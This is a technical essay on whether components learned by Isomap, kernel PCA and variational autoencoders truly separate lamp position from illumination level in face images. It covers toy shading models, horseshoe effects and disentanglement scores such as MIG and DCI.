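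The 698 faces were favourable in other ways too. They all showed the same person, so no axis could reflect identity instead of lighting, and the neighbour graph could not split into a separate piece for each person. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford already knew the three factors, so they had a name ready for each of the three axes. The lighting was also very simple, because only one angle of the lamp varied, over a range that did not form a full circle. *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects* (2025) explains that the set of all possible lighting conditions has infinitely many dimensions, and that researchers limit it by allowing only one point source to move.

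### When the lamp goes all the way round

That last restriction matters because of the condition on Isomap's guarantee. De Silva and Tenenbaum, in *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2002), assume that the hidden factors come from a bounded convex region of flat space, and that the mapping from factors to images preserves lengths. Then, for any small error λ and a large enough sample, the following holds for all pairs of points at once, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes:

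1 − λ ≤ recovered distance / original distance ≤ 1 + λ

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Azimuths from −90 to 90 degrees form a convex region because they lie on a line segment. A full circle of azimuths is not convex, and no single axis can represent it without separating some neighbouring angles. For example, lamps at 10 and 350 degrees are only 20 degrees apart and give nearly the same image, but they would sit near opposite ends of an axis that ran from 0 to 360.

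Trosset and Büyükbaş took 200 evenly spaced points on a closed curve and applied MDS to the distances along it. The first two axes placed the points on a circle and together held 81 percent of the variation in the part of the solution that ordinary space can represent. For a lamp circling a face, such axes would roughly follow the sine and cosine of the azimuth, like the side and frontal scores in PCA. The two axes would also hold equal variation, and one that happened to run from front to back could again be mistaken for illumination level.

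The images can form a closed loop even if the lamp does not travel a full circle. In the two-cheek example, both cheeks are black once the lamp is more than 127 degrees to either side. The Yale lamps reach about 130 degrees in both directions, so both ends of that range would give the same black image. Real faces keep some light along the edge, but the images at the two ends may still be much closer together than one would expect from the angles.

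How serious this failure is depends on the purpose. *Parallel Transport Unfolding* (2018) presents Isomap's inability to handle nonconvex regions correctly as a severe shortcoming. Trosset and Büyükbaş reply that the chain distances converge to the right values without convexity, and that the circle is a good approximate picture of those distances. They agree that recovering the original parameters requires convexity. Someone who wants to call an axis "lamp azimuth" is trying to recover a parameter, so the failure is serious for that purpose.

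Adding elevation also introduces curvature. Lighting directions on a dome form part of a sphere, and no flat map of a hemisphere preserves all distances. Images of a face need not have the dome's exact geometry, and an approximate map can still be useful. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) applies diffusion maps, which derive coordinates from a random walk between similar images, to 64 Yale photographs of one person. It interprets the first coordinate as the lamp's azimuth and the second as its elevation, a case that Isomap's guarantee would not cover.

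The theorem probably doesn't cover the 698 faces either. Donoho and Grimes proved that its condition holds for several simple families of images, such as a black disk sliding over a white background or a cartoon face moving its brows, eyelids and lips. They also found that many three-dimensional changes of view produce curvature, and that the condition fails when objects hide one another. A turning head similarly hides one of its cheeks. *Learning Manifolds in the Wild* goes further, stating that the assumption of preserved lengths breaks down for all but the simplest families. The high correlations for the rendered faces are therefore an experimental success on one data set, and the theorem gives little reason to expect the same from another.

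### Correcting for uneven stretching

De Silva and Tenenbaum relaxed the condition with a variant called conformal Isomap, or C-Isomap. It allows the mapping from factors to images to stretch some regions more than others, provided that the mapping preserves angles. C-Isomap differs from Isomap only in that it divides the length of each link by √(M(i)M(j)), where M(i) is the average distance from image i to its nearest neighbours. Neighbours are farther apart where the mapping has stretched the data, so the division undoes the stretching.

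C-Isomap cleanly separated left-right pose from distance to the camera, one along each axis, in a test on 2,000 rendered faces that varied in both. The ordinary Isomap embedding narrowed as the face moved away, because turning a distant head changes fewer pixels than turning a near one.

Lamp strength should cause the same kind of stretching. In the two-cheek example, the chain from −60 to 60 degrees has length 170 at strength 200 and length 340 at strength 400. If both strength and azimuth varied, Isomap would spread the images into a fan, and neither axis would be azimuth. C-Isomap could in principle straighten the fan into a rectangle, but one side would follow the logarithm of the image's overall brightness rather than the lamp's strength.

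The correction also depends on even sampling of the hidden factors, because C-Isomap cannot otherwise distinguish a stretched region from one with few photographs. De Silva and Tenenbaum found that it tolerates moderately uneven sampling. *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Methods in Climate Data Analysis* (2009) questions how widely C-Isomap applies when nobody knows whether the mapping preserves angles, as is usual with photographs. The theorem for C-Isomap still requires a convex region, so it does not cover a lamp that circles the whole head.

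## Kernel PCA on the Extended Yale faces

All 698 images in the Isomap experiment showed one rendered head, and the researchers knew every rendering setting. Winant and colleagues used photographs of many real people and interpreted two components as illumination level and lamp position. Of these two, only lamp position has recorded values in the Yale photographs. Unlike Isomap, their method has a decoder, and much of the evidence for both interpretations comes from faces it generates. The strength of that evidence depends on how the decoder generates them.

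### From pixels to similarities

Ordinary PCA finds only straight directions among pixel values. *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998) applies PCA to a much longer list of features computed from the pixels, so that a straight direction among the features can follow a curve among the images. One example uses all products of five pixels in a 16-by-16 image. If pixels can repeat within a product, there are about 9.5 billion of these, too many to write out for every image. But PCA can work from inner products alone, which measure how alike two feature lists are, and a kernel function computes those directly from the pixels.

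Winant and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

Here ‖x − y‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the corresponding pixels of images x and y. The similarity k is 1 when the images are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ more. The width σ determines how quickly it falls.

Their setting was σ² = 650, which suggests that they scaled brightness to run from 0 to 1. For two full-size faces on that scale, a difference of 0.2 in every pixel gives a similarity of 0.37, and a difference of 0.5 gives 0.002. Any larger difference also gives practically zero, so the kernel hardly distinguishes very different pairs of images from extremely different ones. (On the scale from 0 to 255, a difference of a single step per pixel would already bring the similarity to zero.)

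The remaining step is PCA on a table of similarities between the 1,720 photographs, with one row and one column per photograph. After centring, each eigenvector of this table corresponds to a component, and its entries are the photographs' coordinates on that component. Winant and colleagues kept the first 20 components.

The three two-cheek images used earlier show what comes out. They were (0, 92) with the lamp on the left, (80, 80) with it ahead and (92, 0) with it on the right. With σ = 60, the similarity is 0.40 between the frontal image and either side image, and 0.10 between the two side images. The centred table has two eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues:

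| Component | Left lamp | Frontal lamp | Right lamp | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Brightness | −0.41 | 0.82 | −0.41 | 0.49 |

These are the same two contrasts that ordinary PCA found, and moving the lamp still changes both. The kernel has changed only their shares of the variance, from 85 and 15 percent to 65 and 35. A narrower kernel would bring the shares closer together. As the kernel's width approaches zero, all the images become equally dissimilar and the two components have equal variance. The choice of σ therefore affects how well the data determine the axes. Winant and colleagues report σ² but no eigenvalues, so readers cannot tell how close the variances of their first two components were.

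### A decoder that averages photographs

The eigenvectors give coordinates for photographs, but turning new coordinates into a picture is a separate problem. Schreurs and Suykens (2018), in *Generative Kernel PCA*, proposed the solution that Winant and colleagues adopted. For a chosen point h* in latent space, the decoder first estimates how similar the missing image x* would be to each training photograph xₖ:

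similarity(xₖ, x*) = Σᵢ k(xₖ, xᵢ) (hᵢ · h*)

The sum runs over all training photographs, and hᵢ holds the coordinates of photograph i. The decoder then keeps the S most similar photographs, rescales their similarities to between 0 and 1, and uses these as weights to average the photographs pixel by pixel.

S has a large effect on the result. When Schreurs and Suykens used 50 images each of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, with S = 10, the decoder averaged only zeros and produced a zero. With 50 images of every digit and S = 100, it produced a mixture of all ten digits that looked most like a 0 and an 8.

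For the faces, S was 45. The usual frontal set has at most 38 photographs for each lamp position, one per person. If Winant and colleagues sampled from that set, any 45 photographs came from at least two lamp positions, so every face they generated blends lamp positions at least a little.

On the two-cheek images, the point halfway between the left-lit and right-lit images is (0, −0.41). With S = 2, the decoder selects those two images, weights them equally and returns (46, 46). The actual frontal image is (80, 80). Its coordinates are (0, 0.82), far from the straight path between the left-lit and right-lit images.

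### The readings and the evidence for them

Winant and colleagues built a tool that plots two components at a time and shows the image decoded from any chosen point. They had used it on handwritten zeros and ones, where the first component seemed to run from one digit to the other and the second to follow the digit's slant. On the faces, they marked four regions, A to D, in the plane of the first two components and generated images from each. The lighting differed visibly between regions.

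They then generated a row of faces between A and B, which grew steadily lighter, and concluded that the first component determines the overall level of illumination. In a second row, from C to D, the light moved from the sitter's right to the left, so they interpreted the second component as the lamp's position.

They also had recorded data for the second reading. When they coloured each photograph by the sign of the lamp's azimuth, faces lit from the sitter's left lay in the top half of the plot and faces lit from the right in the bottom half. This is the best evidence in the experiment, because it uses lamp positions that the method never received and does not depend on the decoder. It establishes that the sign of the second component follows the side of the lamp. The two-colour plot does not show whether the component also follows the angle within each side, or how far it depends on elevation.

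Winant and colleagues called the two components disentangled because knowing how brightly a face is lit does not reveal which side the light comes from. They added that the method can control the brightness regardless of the light's position.

Their next plot shows the photographs of one person with the lamp at zero elevation and at different azimuths. The points follow a roughly circular path, so a change in azimuth alone moves a photograph along both components. If the second component were lamp position and the first were something separate, the points would lie along a line parallel to the second axis. Winant and colleagues explained that azimuth affects both components because a lamp further to the side sends less light onto the visible face. They concluded that position and illumination are correlated in the photographs, but that kernel PCA disentangles them and allows each to be changed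 separately when generating images.

### One lamp angle that looks like two factors

A small model can test whether this evidence requires two separate factors. In the model, the face is a curved strip that runs across the picture at eye level. The direction its surface faces, φ, increases evenly from −90 degrees at the left edge to 90 degrees at the right. Reflectance is the same everywhere. A lamp of constant strength 1 stands at eye level at azimuth θ. Under Lambertian shading, the brightness at φ is max(0, cos(φ − θ)).

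For a lamp between 0 and 90 degrees, the lit part of the strip runs from φ = θ − 90 to φ = 90. Adding up the brightness (with angles in radians) gives sin θ + cos θ for the right half and 1 − sin θ for the left half. Hence:

total = 1 + cos θ

right minus left = 2 sin θ + cos θ − 1

| Lamp azimuth | Right half | Left half | Total | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
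| 30° | 1.37 | 0.50 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| 60° | 1.37 | 0.13 | 1.50 | 1.23 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A lamp on the left gives the mirror image, with the same total and a difference of opposite sign. Someone who saw only the last two columns for many lamp positions would probably call them illumination level and lamp position, even though a single angle determines both.

When the lamp positions are symmetric about the front, the two quantities have zero correlation, even though the azimuth determines both exactly. Kernel PCA guarantees that its components are uncorrelated, so zero correlation between them is not a finding about the data.

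The strip also meets the criterion that Winant and colleagues used, because the level does not determine which side the lamp is on. A total of 1.5, for example, occurs with the lamp at 60 degrees on either side. Any face that darkens equally in both directions would meet the criterion. The level still depends on the lamp's position, but the criterion does not test for that dependence.

Plotting total against difference for lamps from −90 to 90 degrees gives a curve much like the one-person path. The seven points at 30-degree steps all lie at distances of 1.00 to 1.33 from (1, 0), so the path is roughly circular. The strip has no variation in lamp strength and no learned model, yet it reproduces the main features of the plots: a bright-to-dark axis, a left-to-right axis, and an arc when the azimuth changes.

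Even the difference between right and left doesn't track lamp position exactly, because it peaks near 63 degrees and then falls as the lit side gets darker. Lamps at 37 and 90 degrees both give a difference of 1.00, and they differ only in the total (1.80 and 1.00). A component that followed this difference would still have the correct sign for every lamp, so it would pass the test with two colours.

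The strip leaves out noses, cast shadows and elevation. It also gives every surface direction equal weight, although the sides of a curved face are foreshortened in a photograph. Correcting for that makes the total fall faster as the lamp moves aside, to 61 percent of its frontal value at 60 degrees instead of 75 percent, so the link between position and illumination is stronger than it appears in the table.

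### Why the generated rows look smooth

The decoder itself largely produces the near-smoothness in a row of faces, so a smooth row is weak evidence that the components follow a continuous change in the scene. The weights change gradually as the chosen point moves. When one photograph replaces another among the top 45, the two have equal weights, the smallest in the average, so the replacement changes the picture by at most one forty-fifth of the difference between them. Only a rapid run of replacements can produce a visible jump.

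The important test is whether the intermediate faces look like a face under one moving lamp. On the strip, an equal average of the images with the lamp at −60 and at 60 degrees is the same as an image with two half-strength lamps at those angles. The next table compares this average with the image under a single frontal lamp.

| Direction of the surface | Average of the −60° and 60° images | One frontal lamp |
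|---|---|---|
| 0° (centre) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 30° to either side | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 60° to either side | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90° to either side | 0.43 | 0 |

The averaged strip is almost evenly grey, while the real frontal image is bright in the middle and black at the edges. Without the frontal image for comparison, a viewer could easily mistake the averaged series for images lit by a moving lamp.

Both end images in this series have a total brightness of 1.5, and so does every weighted average of them. The side of the light therefore changes while the overall level stays the same. A real lamp of fixed strength would raise the total to 2 as it passed the front. Winant and colleagues took separate control of side and level as a sign that kernel PCA had disentangled them, but plain averaging can provide the same control without any information about the lamp.

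Dimming raises a similar problem. Suppose someone wants a frontally lit face at half the brightness and moves along the first component while keeping the second at zero. On the strip, a half-strength frontal lamp gives a total of 1 and a difference of 0. The average of the images lit from −90 and 90 degrees has the same total and difference, so both images would sit at the same point in a plot of total against difference. But the average has a black centre and edges with a brightness of 0.5, the reverse of the dimmed frontal image.

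The Yale dataset has no photographs taken with a half-strength frontal lamp, so the decoder has to construct the face at such a point from whatever dark, balanced photographs lie nearby. These might be a mixture of faces lit from the left and faces lit from the right, faces lit from high above, or photographs taken with no lamp on. In each case the row from A to B would grow lighter as reported. The remaining 18 components may guide the decoder towards better matches, which is a reason to check the faces instead of assuming they are wrong.

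Winant and colleagues ran kernel PCA on 130 photographs of two people, presumably 65 of each, which would cover the 64 lamp positions and one photograph with no lamp on. Changing the fourth component turned one person into the other. The change was smooth in two of their three published examples but not in the third, which they called a major limitation. The method mainly picks up global features such as lighting and has difficulty with small local ones such as eyes, so it needs well-aligned faces.

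This contrast fits the way the decoder works. An average of two images of one person under different lamps still looks like a face, because light from several lamps adds up in the same way. Averaging two people whose eyes are in slightly different places gives doubled or blurred eyes, which no real face has. Blends are therefore hardest to recognise when the factor is lighting, so smooth lighting rows call for more caution than smooth identity rows.

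### The horseshoe

Statisticians have long known that one smoothly changing variable can produce an arc across two components, a pattern they call a horseshoe. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) compared 401 members of the United States House of Representatives by how often they disagreed over 669 votes in 2005. Multidimensional scaling placed the members on two horseshoes, one for each party.

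To explain the shape, they analysed an idealised case in which members stand at equal intervals along a single left-to-right line. The dissimilarity of two members is 1 − exp(−d), where d is the distance between them on the line. It is accurate for near neighbours and flattens out for distant pairs, much as the Gaussian kernel does for very different faces. If x is a member's place on the line, from 0 to 1, the first two components are approximately:

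first = sin(3.67(x − ½)), with eigenvalue 0.07

second = cos(6.39(x − ½)), with eigenvalue 0.02

| Place on the line | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| ¼ | −0.79 | −0.03 |
| ½ | 0 | 1.00 |
| ¾ | 0.79 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.97 | −1.00 |

The first component follows the order along almost the whole line. The second separates the middle from both ends, although the model has no second political factor. If the line instead represents a lamp's azimuth, the first component looks like lamp position. The second looks like illumination level, because the middle of the line is frontal light and the ends are side light.

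The result also applies to kernel PCA because, as Diaconis and colleagues note, kernel PCA with a kernel that depends only on distance is equivalent to multidimensional scaling in the feature space. Their formulas are for an exponential kernel and evenly spaced points, so the exact numbers do not apply to the faces.

Smooth signals that shift in time or space produce a closely related effect. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's demonstration that PCA turns such signals into wave-like components, even when nothing in the data oscillates. The strip is an example, since moving the lamp slides one smooth hump of light across the surface. Dyer and Kording add that plots of the leading components against each other often have shapes that look easy to interpret, and that any such result is "compatible with a large family of potential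 realities". In population genetics, researchers interpreted waves in maps of human genetic variation as traces of particular ancient migrations, but PCA tends to produce such waves from any data that vary smoothly over a map.

A categorical factor can also spread over several components. In *Generative Restricted Kernel Machines* (2019), Pandey, Schreurs and Suykens applied kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel to points in three clusters. Moving along the first component led from cluster 3 to 2 to 1, and moving along the second led from 2 to 3 to 1, so both components encoded cluster membership. The next three components each captured variation within one cluster.

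Some researchers object to calling the horseshoe an artefact. Shah, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots*, examined measurements of gene activity in single cells, where horseshoes are common. In embryo data, position along the curve followed the stage of development, which is a real gradient. Simulated data with a gradual progression gave a horseshoe, while data made of separate blocks did not. The researchers also produced horseshoes from data in which the distances between far-apart samples did not level off, so levelling off cannot be the whole explanation.

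The two positions are compatible for the faces. The arc is informative because the order of the photographs along it reflects a real property, the lamp's azimuth, but it would be a mistake to read the arc's two axes as two causes.

The order of the components fits the horseshoe account less well. In the idealised model, the component that looks like position comes first, with about three times the eigenvalue of the other, but Winant and colleagues found that illumination level came first. Other differences in brightness among the Yale photographs could explain this. Lamps high above the head darken the face without favouring a side, some photographs have no lamp on, and skin differs from person to person. Each adds variance to a bright-to-dark component. In PCA theory for lamps spread over all directions, the frontal pattern of a face also comes before the side pattern. The illumination component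 is therefore probably more than the second component of an azimuth horseshoe, though none of these explanations requires the strength of the lamp to vary.

### What separate control is good for

Winant and colleagues wanted to explore a latent space and generate images with chosen properties, and two useful controls are enough for that. Someone editing a portrait may want a darker face with the light still coming from the left, and it doesn't matter to them whether brightness ever varied on its own in the training photographs. The averaged pictures are also physically possible, since several weaker lamps could produce them.

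Reading the first component as illumination level may also be correct, since it darkens when the lamp moves aside, as an illumination level should. But "disentangled" is too strong. The lamp's position is the physical factor that someone set in the Yale photographs, and changing the azimuth alone moves both components. It is more natural to say that the first two components together encode the azimuth, much as a cosine and a sine would, with other influences on brightness mixed into the first.

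Winant and colleagues end the paper by proposing to move through latent space along curves that pass through densely populated regions, instead of along straight lines. From left-lit to right-lit faces, such a curve would pass through photographs with frontal light, and the generated row would look much more like the effect of one moving lamp. However, both components would change along the curve, so a user would gain realistic movement of the light but lose separate control of the components.

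### Checks that would test the reading

Winant and colleagues did not report any of the checks below. They are proposals, and all of them could use the existing photographs.

The easiest test is to compare generated faces with real ones. If the row from C to D shows one lamp moving, its midpoint should resemble a photograph taken with the lamp in front. Otherwise, it should resemble an average of side-lit faces. For the row from A to B, one can divide the darker face by the lighter one, pixel by pixel. A change in lamp strength alone gives the same ratio everywhere. If the ratio is lower on the bridge of the nose than on the cheeks, the pattern of light has changed as well.

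A direct test of the first component is to halve every pixel value in a photograph and calculate its new coordinates. For linear pixel values this is the same as halving the strength of the lamp. If the first component is illumination level and the second is lamp position, only the first should move. The two-cheek example shows why the test needs side-lit photographs:

| Image | Side component, before and after halving | Brightness component, before and after halving |
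|---|---|---|
| Frontal lamp | 0 and 0 | 0.82 and −0.02 |
| Right lamp | 0.71 and 0.40 | −0.41 and −0.40 |

For the frontal image, only the brightness component changes, as expected if the reading is correct. For the right-lit image, the brightness component barely changes and the side component falls by more than 40%, although the lamp has not moved. A researcher who tested only frontal photographs would wrongly conclude that the components separate the lamp's strength from its position.

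A failure would also need careful interpretation, because a Gaussian kernel gives an image unlike any training photograph a similarity near zero to all of them, and its coordinates are then a poor guide to its lighting. To avoid this, one could multiply each training photograph by its own random factor between 0.5 and 1, record the factors and train again. Lighting strength would then vary independently of position in the training set, with known values. A component that tracked those values but did not vary with the lamp's angles would be good evidence for a separate strength factor. If no component did so, kernel PCA would have failed to separate strength from position even under favourable conditions.

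Regression would show what the existing components contain. It should predict each component from the lamp's direction, written as three coordinates, rather than from the raw angles. The sideways coordinate is sin(azimuth) × cos(elevation), which is 0.87 for a lamp at 60 degrees azimuth and eye level but 0.43 for one at the same azimuth and 60 degrees elevation. The regression should also include curved terms and the sitter's identity. Because the rig kept the lamps at a fixed strength, direction and identity should account for nearly all of the first component, except in the photographs with no lamp on. The fitted terms would show how much of that component depends on azimuth, on elevation and on the sitter.

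To test that last part on unseen people, one could fit the model to the 28 people added in the extended database, then place the photographs of the original ten in the same latent space using only their similarities to the training photographs. Skin that reflects half as much light halves every pixel value, just as a lamp of half the strength does. If two people under the same lamp have different values of the first component because one has darker skin, the component measures the brightness of the picture rather than the light that reaches the face.

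## Variational autoencoders on rendered faces

The decoder in the kernel PCA experiment could only average existing photographs. A variational autoencoder (VAE) instead trains a neural network to produce the image. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers applied VAEs and a rival method to computer-rendered faces. The renderer's settings are recorded, so researchers can check a lighting component against the lamp's true position. Even so, the first two experiments relied on viewing traversals, and only the third computed a score.

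### The objective, term by term

A VAE has two networks. For each component, the encoder takes an image x and outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s. Training draws a random value from the bell curve with that mean and spread, and the decoder turns the drawn values, z, into an image. Both networks learn together to maximise this quantity, averaged over all images:

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

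The first term, for reconstruction, is high when the decoder, given z, assigns a high probability to the original image. In the second term, q(z|x) stands for the encoder's bell curves for image x, and p(z) is a fixed reference in which every component independently has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the encoder's curves depart from the reference. For one component it equals ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). A component with m = 0 and s = 1 for every image incurs no penalty and carries no information. With m = 1, making the encoding more precise by reducing s from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the penalty from 0.82 to 2.31.

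An ordinary VAE has β = 1. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) raised β above 1 in *β-VAE*. They argued that a tight limit on information forces the model to find an efficient description, and that an efficient description of independent factors should use separate components.

That argument is incomplete, because the reference distribution is unchanged by rotation and so cannot favour one set of axes. The preference comes from the encoder's noise. Suppose all the networks are linear and two factors change the image along perpendicular patterns, with variances of 10 and 2 in units of the pixel noise the decoder assumes. With one component per pattern, the part of the loss that depends on the axes is (β/2)(ln 10 + ln 2), or 1.50β. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, each component has the average variance of 6, and this part rises to (β/2)(2 ln 6), or 1.79β. Separate axes give a lower loss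 because the encoder can describe the strong pattern precisely and the weak one roughly, whereas the rotated components need equal precision.

The advantage of separate axes, 0.29β, grows with the penalty. Once β exceeds 2, however, encoding the weaker pattern would add more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, so the model drops it. If both variances were 6, every rotation would give the same loss, just as side and vertical lighting tie in PCA of a sphere. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) makes the connection with PCA explicit and finds that, on photographs of celebrities, the leading β-VAE components also follow whatever most affects reconstruction. For a neural decoder the linear calculation is only a local approximation, but it suggests that β-VAE separates factors partly by how much they change the pixels.

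Higgins and colleagues found that high values of β can blur the reconstructions and lose factors that change the pixels only slightly, and that components become entangled when β is too low or too high. A faint shadow might therefore disappear at the setting that separates the other factors. When no labels exist, they recommend choosing β by viewing traversals. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it makes the same traversals weaker evidence for naming its components, because the researcher has already chosen β so that the components look separate.

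### Lighting components identified by eye

The rendered faces come from a three-dimensional face model. *Relevance Factor VAE* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists 50 identities, 21 head azimuths, 11 head elevations and 11 lighting settings, which makes 127,050 combinations. The lighting setting is a single angle, as in Isomap's 698 faces. It gives the lamp's position along the horizon, so the data have no lamp elevation and no listed lamp strength.

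*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images from random numbers while a second network learns to distinguish those images from the training images. InfoGAN reserves a few of the random numbers as codes and rewards the generator when another network can recover the codes from the image. The reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and images. One of the five continuous codes appeared to change the direction of the light.

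From five runs, Chen, Duan and colleagues published the pictures that most resembled earlier supervised results. They also used different training settings for head azimuth, head elevation and lighting. The pictures therefore show that InfoGAN can learn a lighting code, but not that a single network can separate lighting from both pose angles. The reward also does not specifically favour physical factors, because a code that moved the lamp and turned the head together could be just as easy to recover.

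*Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (2015) had already used a stricter check, plotting the light and pose its model recovered against their true values. The model was trained on batches that varied one factor at a time. The plot for head azimuth had a jump at 0 degrees, where the face looks straight ahead.

Higgins and colleagues trained β-VAE on the rendered faces with β = 20 and 32 components, and again compared traversals. They judged that β-VAE, the plain VAE, InfoGAN and the supervised model had all separated lighting and head elevation. The methods differed only in how well they handled head azimuth. The lighting component is poor evidence that the heavier penalty helps, since the plain VAE learned one too. Lighting is probably easy to learn here because it is a single lamp angle that varies independently of everything else and changes many pixels.

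### Penalising only the dependence

β-VAE's penalty also falls on information that the components ought to keep. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the KL term, averaged over a data set, is the sum of three parts:

I(z; n) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first part is the information the components carry about which image, n, they describe. The second is the total correlation, which measures how much the components depend on one another across the data set. Here q(z) is their joint distribution, and ∏ q(zⱼ) is what that distribution would be if they were independent. The third measures how far each component's overall distribution is from the reference bell curve. β-VAE multiplies all three by β. The new method, β-TCVAE, multiplies only the total correlation, so it can encourage independence while discarding less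 information about the image.

Total correlation detects dependence that ordinary correlation misses. In Hyvärinen's example of four points, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the coordinates are uncorrelated. Each coordinate has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the pair has an entropy of 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. Rotating the points by 45 degrees makes the coordinates independent and reduces the total correlation to zero.

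But those four points are also the cosine and sine of an azimuth that moves in steps of 90 degrees. β-TCVAE would penalise these coordinates, although they are a natural way to describe a lamp circling a head. Rotating the axes can remove the penalty when the lamp has four positions, but not when it has eight evenly spaced ones.

### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues also introduced a score, the mutual information gap (MIG). For each recorded factor v, it takes the component with the most information about v, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy H(v):

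MIG = average over factors of [I(best; v) − I(second; v)] / H(v)

For example, suppose that a lamp has eight equally likely azimuths (3 bits) and a head has four equally likely poses (2 bits), and that a model with three components carries the following information:

| Information, in bits | Lamp azimuth | Head pose |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Component 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Component 3 | 0 | 1.6 |

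The gap for the lamp is (2.4 − 0.6)/3 = 0.60 and the gap for pose is (1.6 − 0.3)/2 = 0.65, so the MIG is 0.625. If component 2 also had 2.4 bits about the lamp, the lamp's gap would be zero.

The subtraction corrects a weakness in an earlier score by Higgins and colleagues, which tests whether a simple classifier can identify which factor stayed fixed across pairs of images. On simple two-dimensional shapes, PCA scored 85 percent on this test and a plain VAE scored 62 percent. Chen, Li and colleagues trained 200 β-VAEs on the shapes and found one that ranked above 75 percent of the models on the older score but above only 26 percent on MIG. Two of that model's components rotated the shape in opposite directions, and its position components were not aligned with the true axes.

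On the rendered faces, β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG of the methods compared. Some of its runs scored much lower than the rest, but still above the VAE and InfoGAN medians. *Information Competing Process for Learning Diversified Representations* (Hu, Ji and colleagues, 2019) later reported a MIG of 0.54 for β-VAE, 0.62 for β-TCVAE and 0.73 for its own method on the same data.

These numbers average over head azimuth, head elevation and lighting. Gaps of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.06 would also give 0.62, so the average does not establish that the lighting component is good. Publishing the three gaps separately would have shown whether it is, without another experiment. Chen, Li and colleagues also tested β-TCVAE on faces with correlated factors, where good models became less likely, but they varied only the pose and kept the lighting fixed.

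### What the scores reward

Eastwood and Williams introduced a second family of scores, called disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). To compute them, researchers train a predictor for each factor and record how much it relies on each component. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses boosted decision trees as the predictors, with 10,000 training images and 5,000 test images.

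Disentanglement measures what Almudévar and Ortega call modularity. Each component's score is 1 minus the entropy of its shares of importance across the factors, and the overall score gives more weight to more important components. Completeness measures compactness by applying the same formula to each factor's shares across the components. Both scores run from 0 to 1 if the base of the logarithm is the number of factors for disentanglement and the number of components for completeness. Informativeness reflects the prediction error. It also depends on the predictor because, as *DCI-ES* (2022) points out, a predictor with too little capacity misses information that the components contain.

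Three idealised descriptions of a lamp and a head pose, each with three components available, show how differently the scores behave:

| Description | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp in one component, pose in another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp's full circle in two components, pose in the third | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Lamp and pose packed into one component | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The middle row uses the four lamp positions from above, stored as a cosine and a sine. Together the two components determine the azimuth exactly, and neither responds to pose. Each carries 1.5 of the azimuth's 2 bits, so the gap between them is zero and the lamp adds nothing to MIG. Completeness also falls, because two components encode the azimuth. Only disentanglement reaches its maximum, even though this is a good description of the lighting.

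The last row shows the opposite problem, a perfect MIG for a component that is useless as a lighting control. The component stores 4 × (lamp number) + (pose number), which determines both factors, and the other components carry no information about either, so each factor has the largest possible gap. A VAE's noise and Gaussian prior make such packing unlikely, but a high MIG still needs a disentanglement score beside it to check for this.

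In practice, models do split circular factors over two components. On the two-dimensional shapes, two of the β-VAE components that Higgins and colleagues examined seemed to encode the cosine and sine of rotation. The model of Kim and colleagues also spread the rotation of ovals over two components. Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge that MIG handles rotation less clearly. They attribute this to symmetry, since an oval looks the same after half a turn, and expect it only in simple data sets. A lamp circling a head has no such symmetry but still needs two components, so the difficulty is wider than they suggest. One remedy is to score the pair as a group. Together the two components hold 2 bits about the azimuth and the pose component holds none, which gives a gap of 1.

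*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticizes DCI by constructing a representation in which each component reflects one factor well and the others equally poorly. This representation meets the paper's criterion for disentanglement, but its DCI score is only 0.6.

Kim and colleagues computed DCI on the rendered faces, with identity as a fourth factor. The table gives the values for a linear predictor. FactorVAE also penalises total correlation, and RF-VAE, their own method, learns which components matter.

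| Model | Disentanglement | Completeness | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| β-VAE | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| FactorVAE | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| RF-VAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Even the plain VAE scored 0.96 for disentanglement, which is consistent with the earlier impression that these faces are easy to disentangle. It spread the four factors over eight active components, while β-VAE used six and RF-VAE used exactly four. One of RF-VAE's components followed the lighting in traversals, so RF-VAE might suit someone who wants a lighting slider. However, its components predicted the factors less accurately, so it might not suit someone who wants to estimate the lamp's position.

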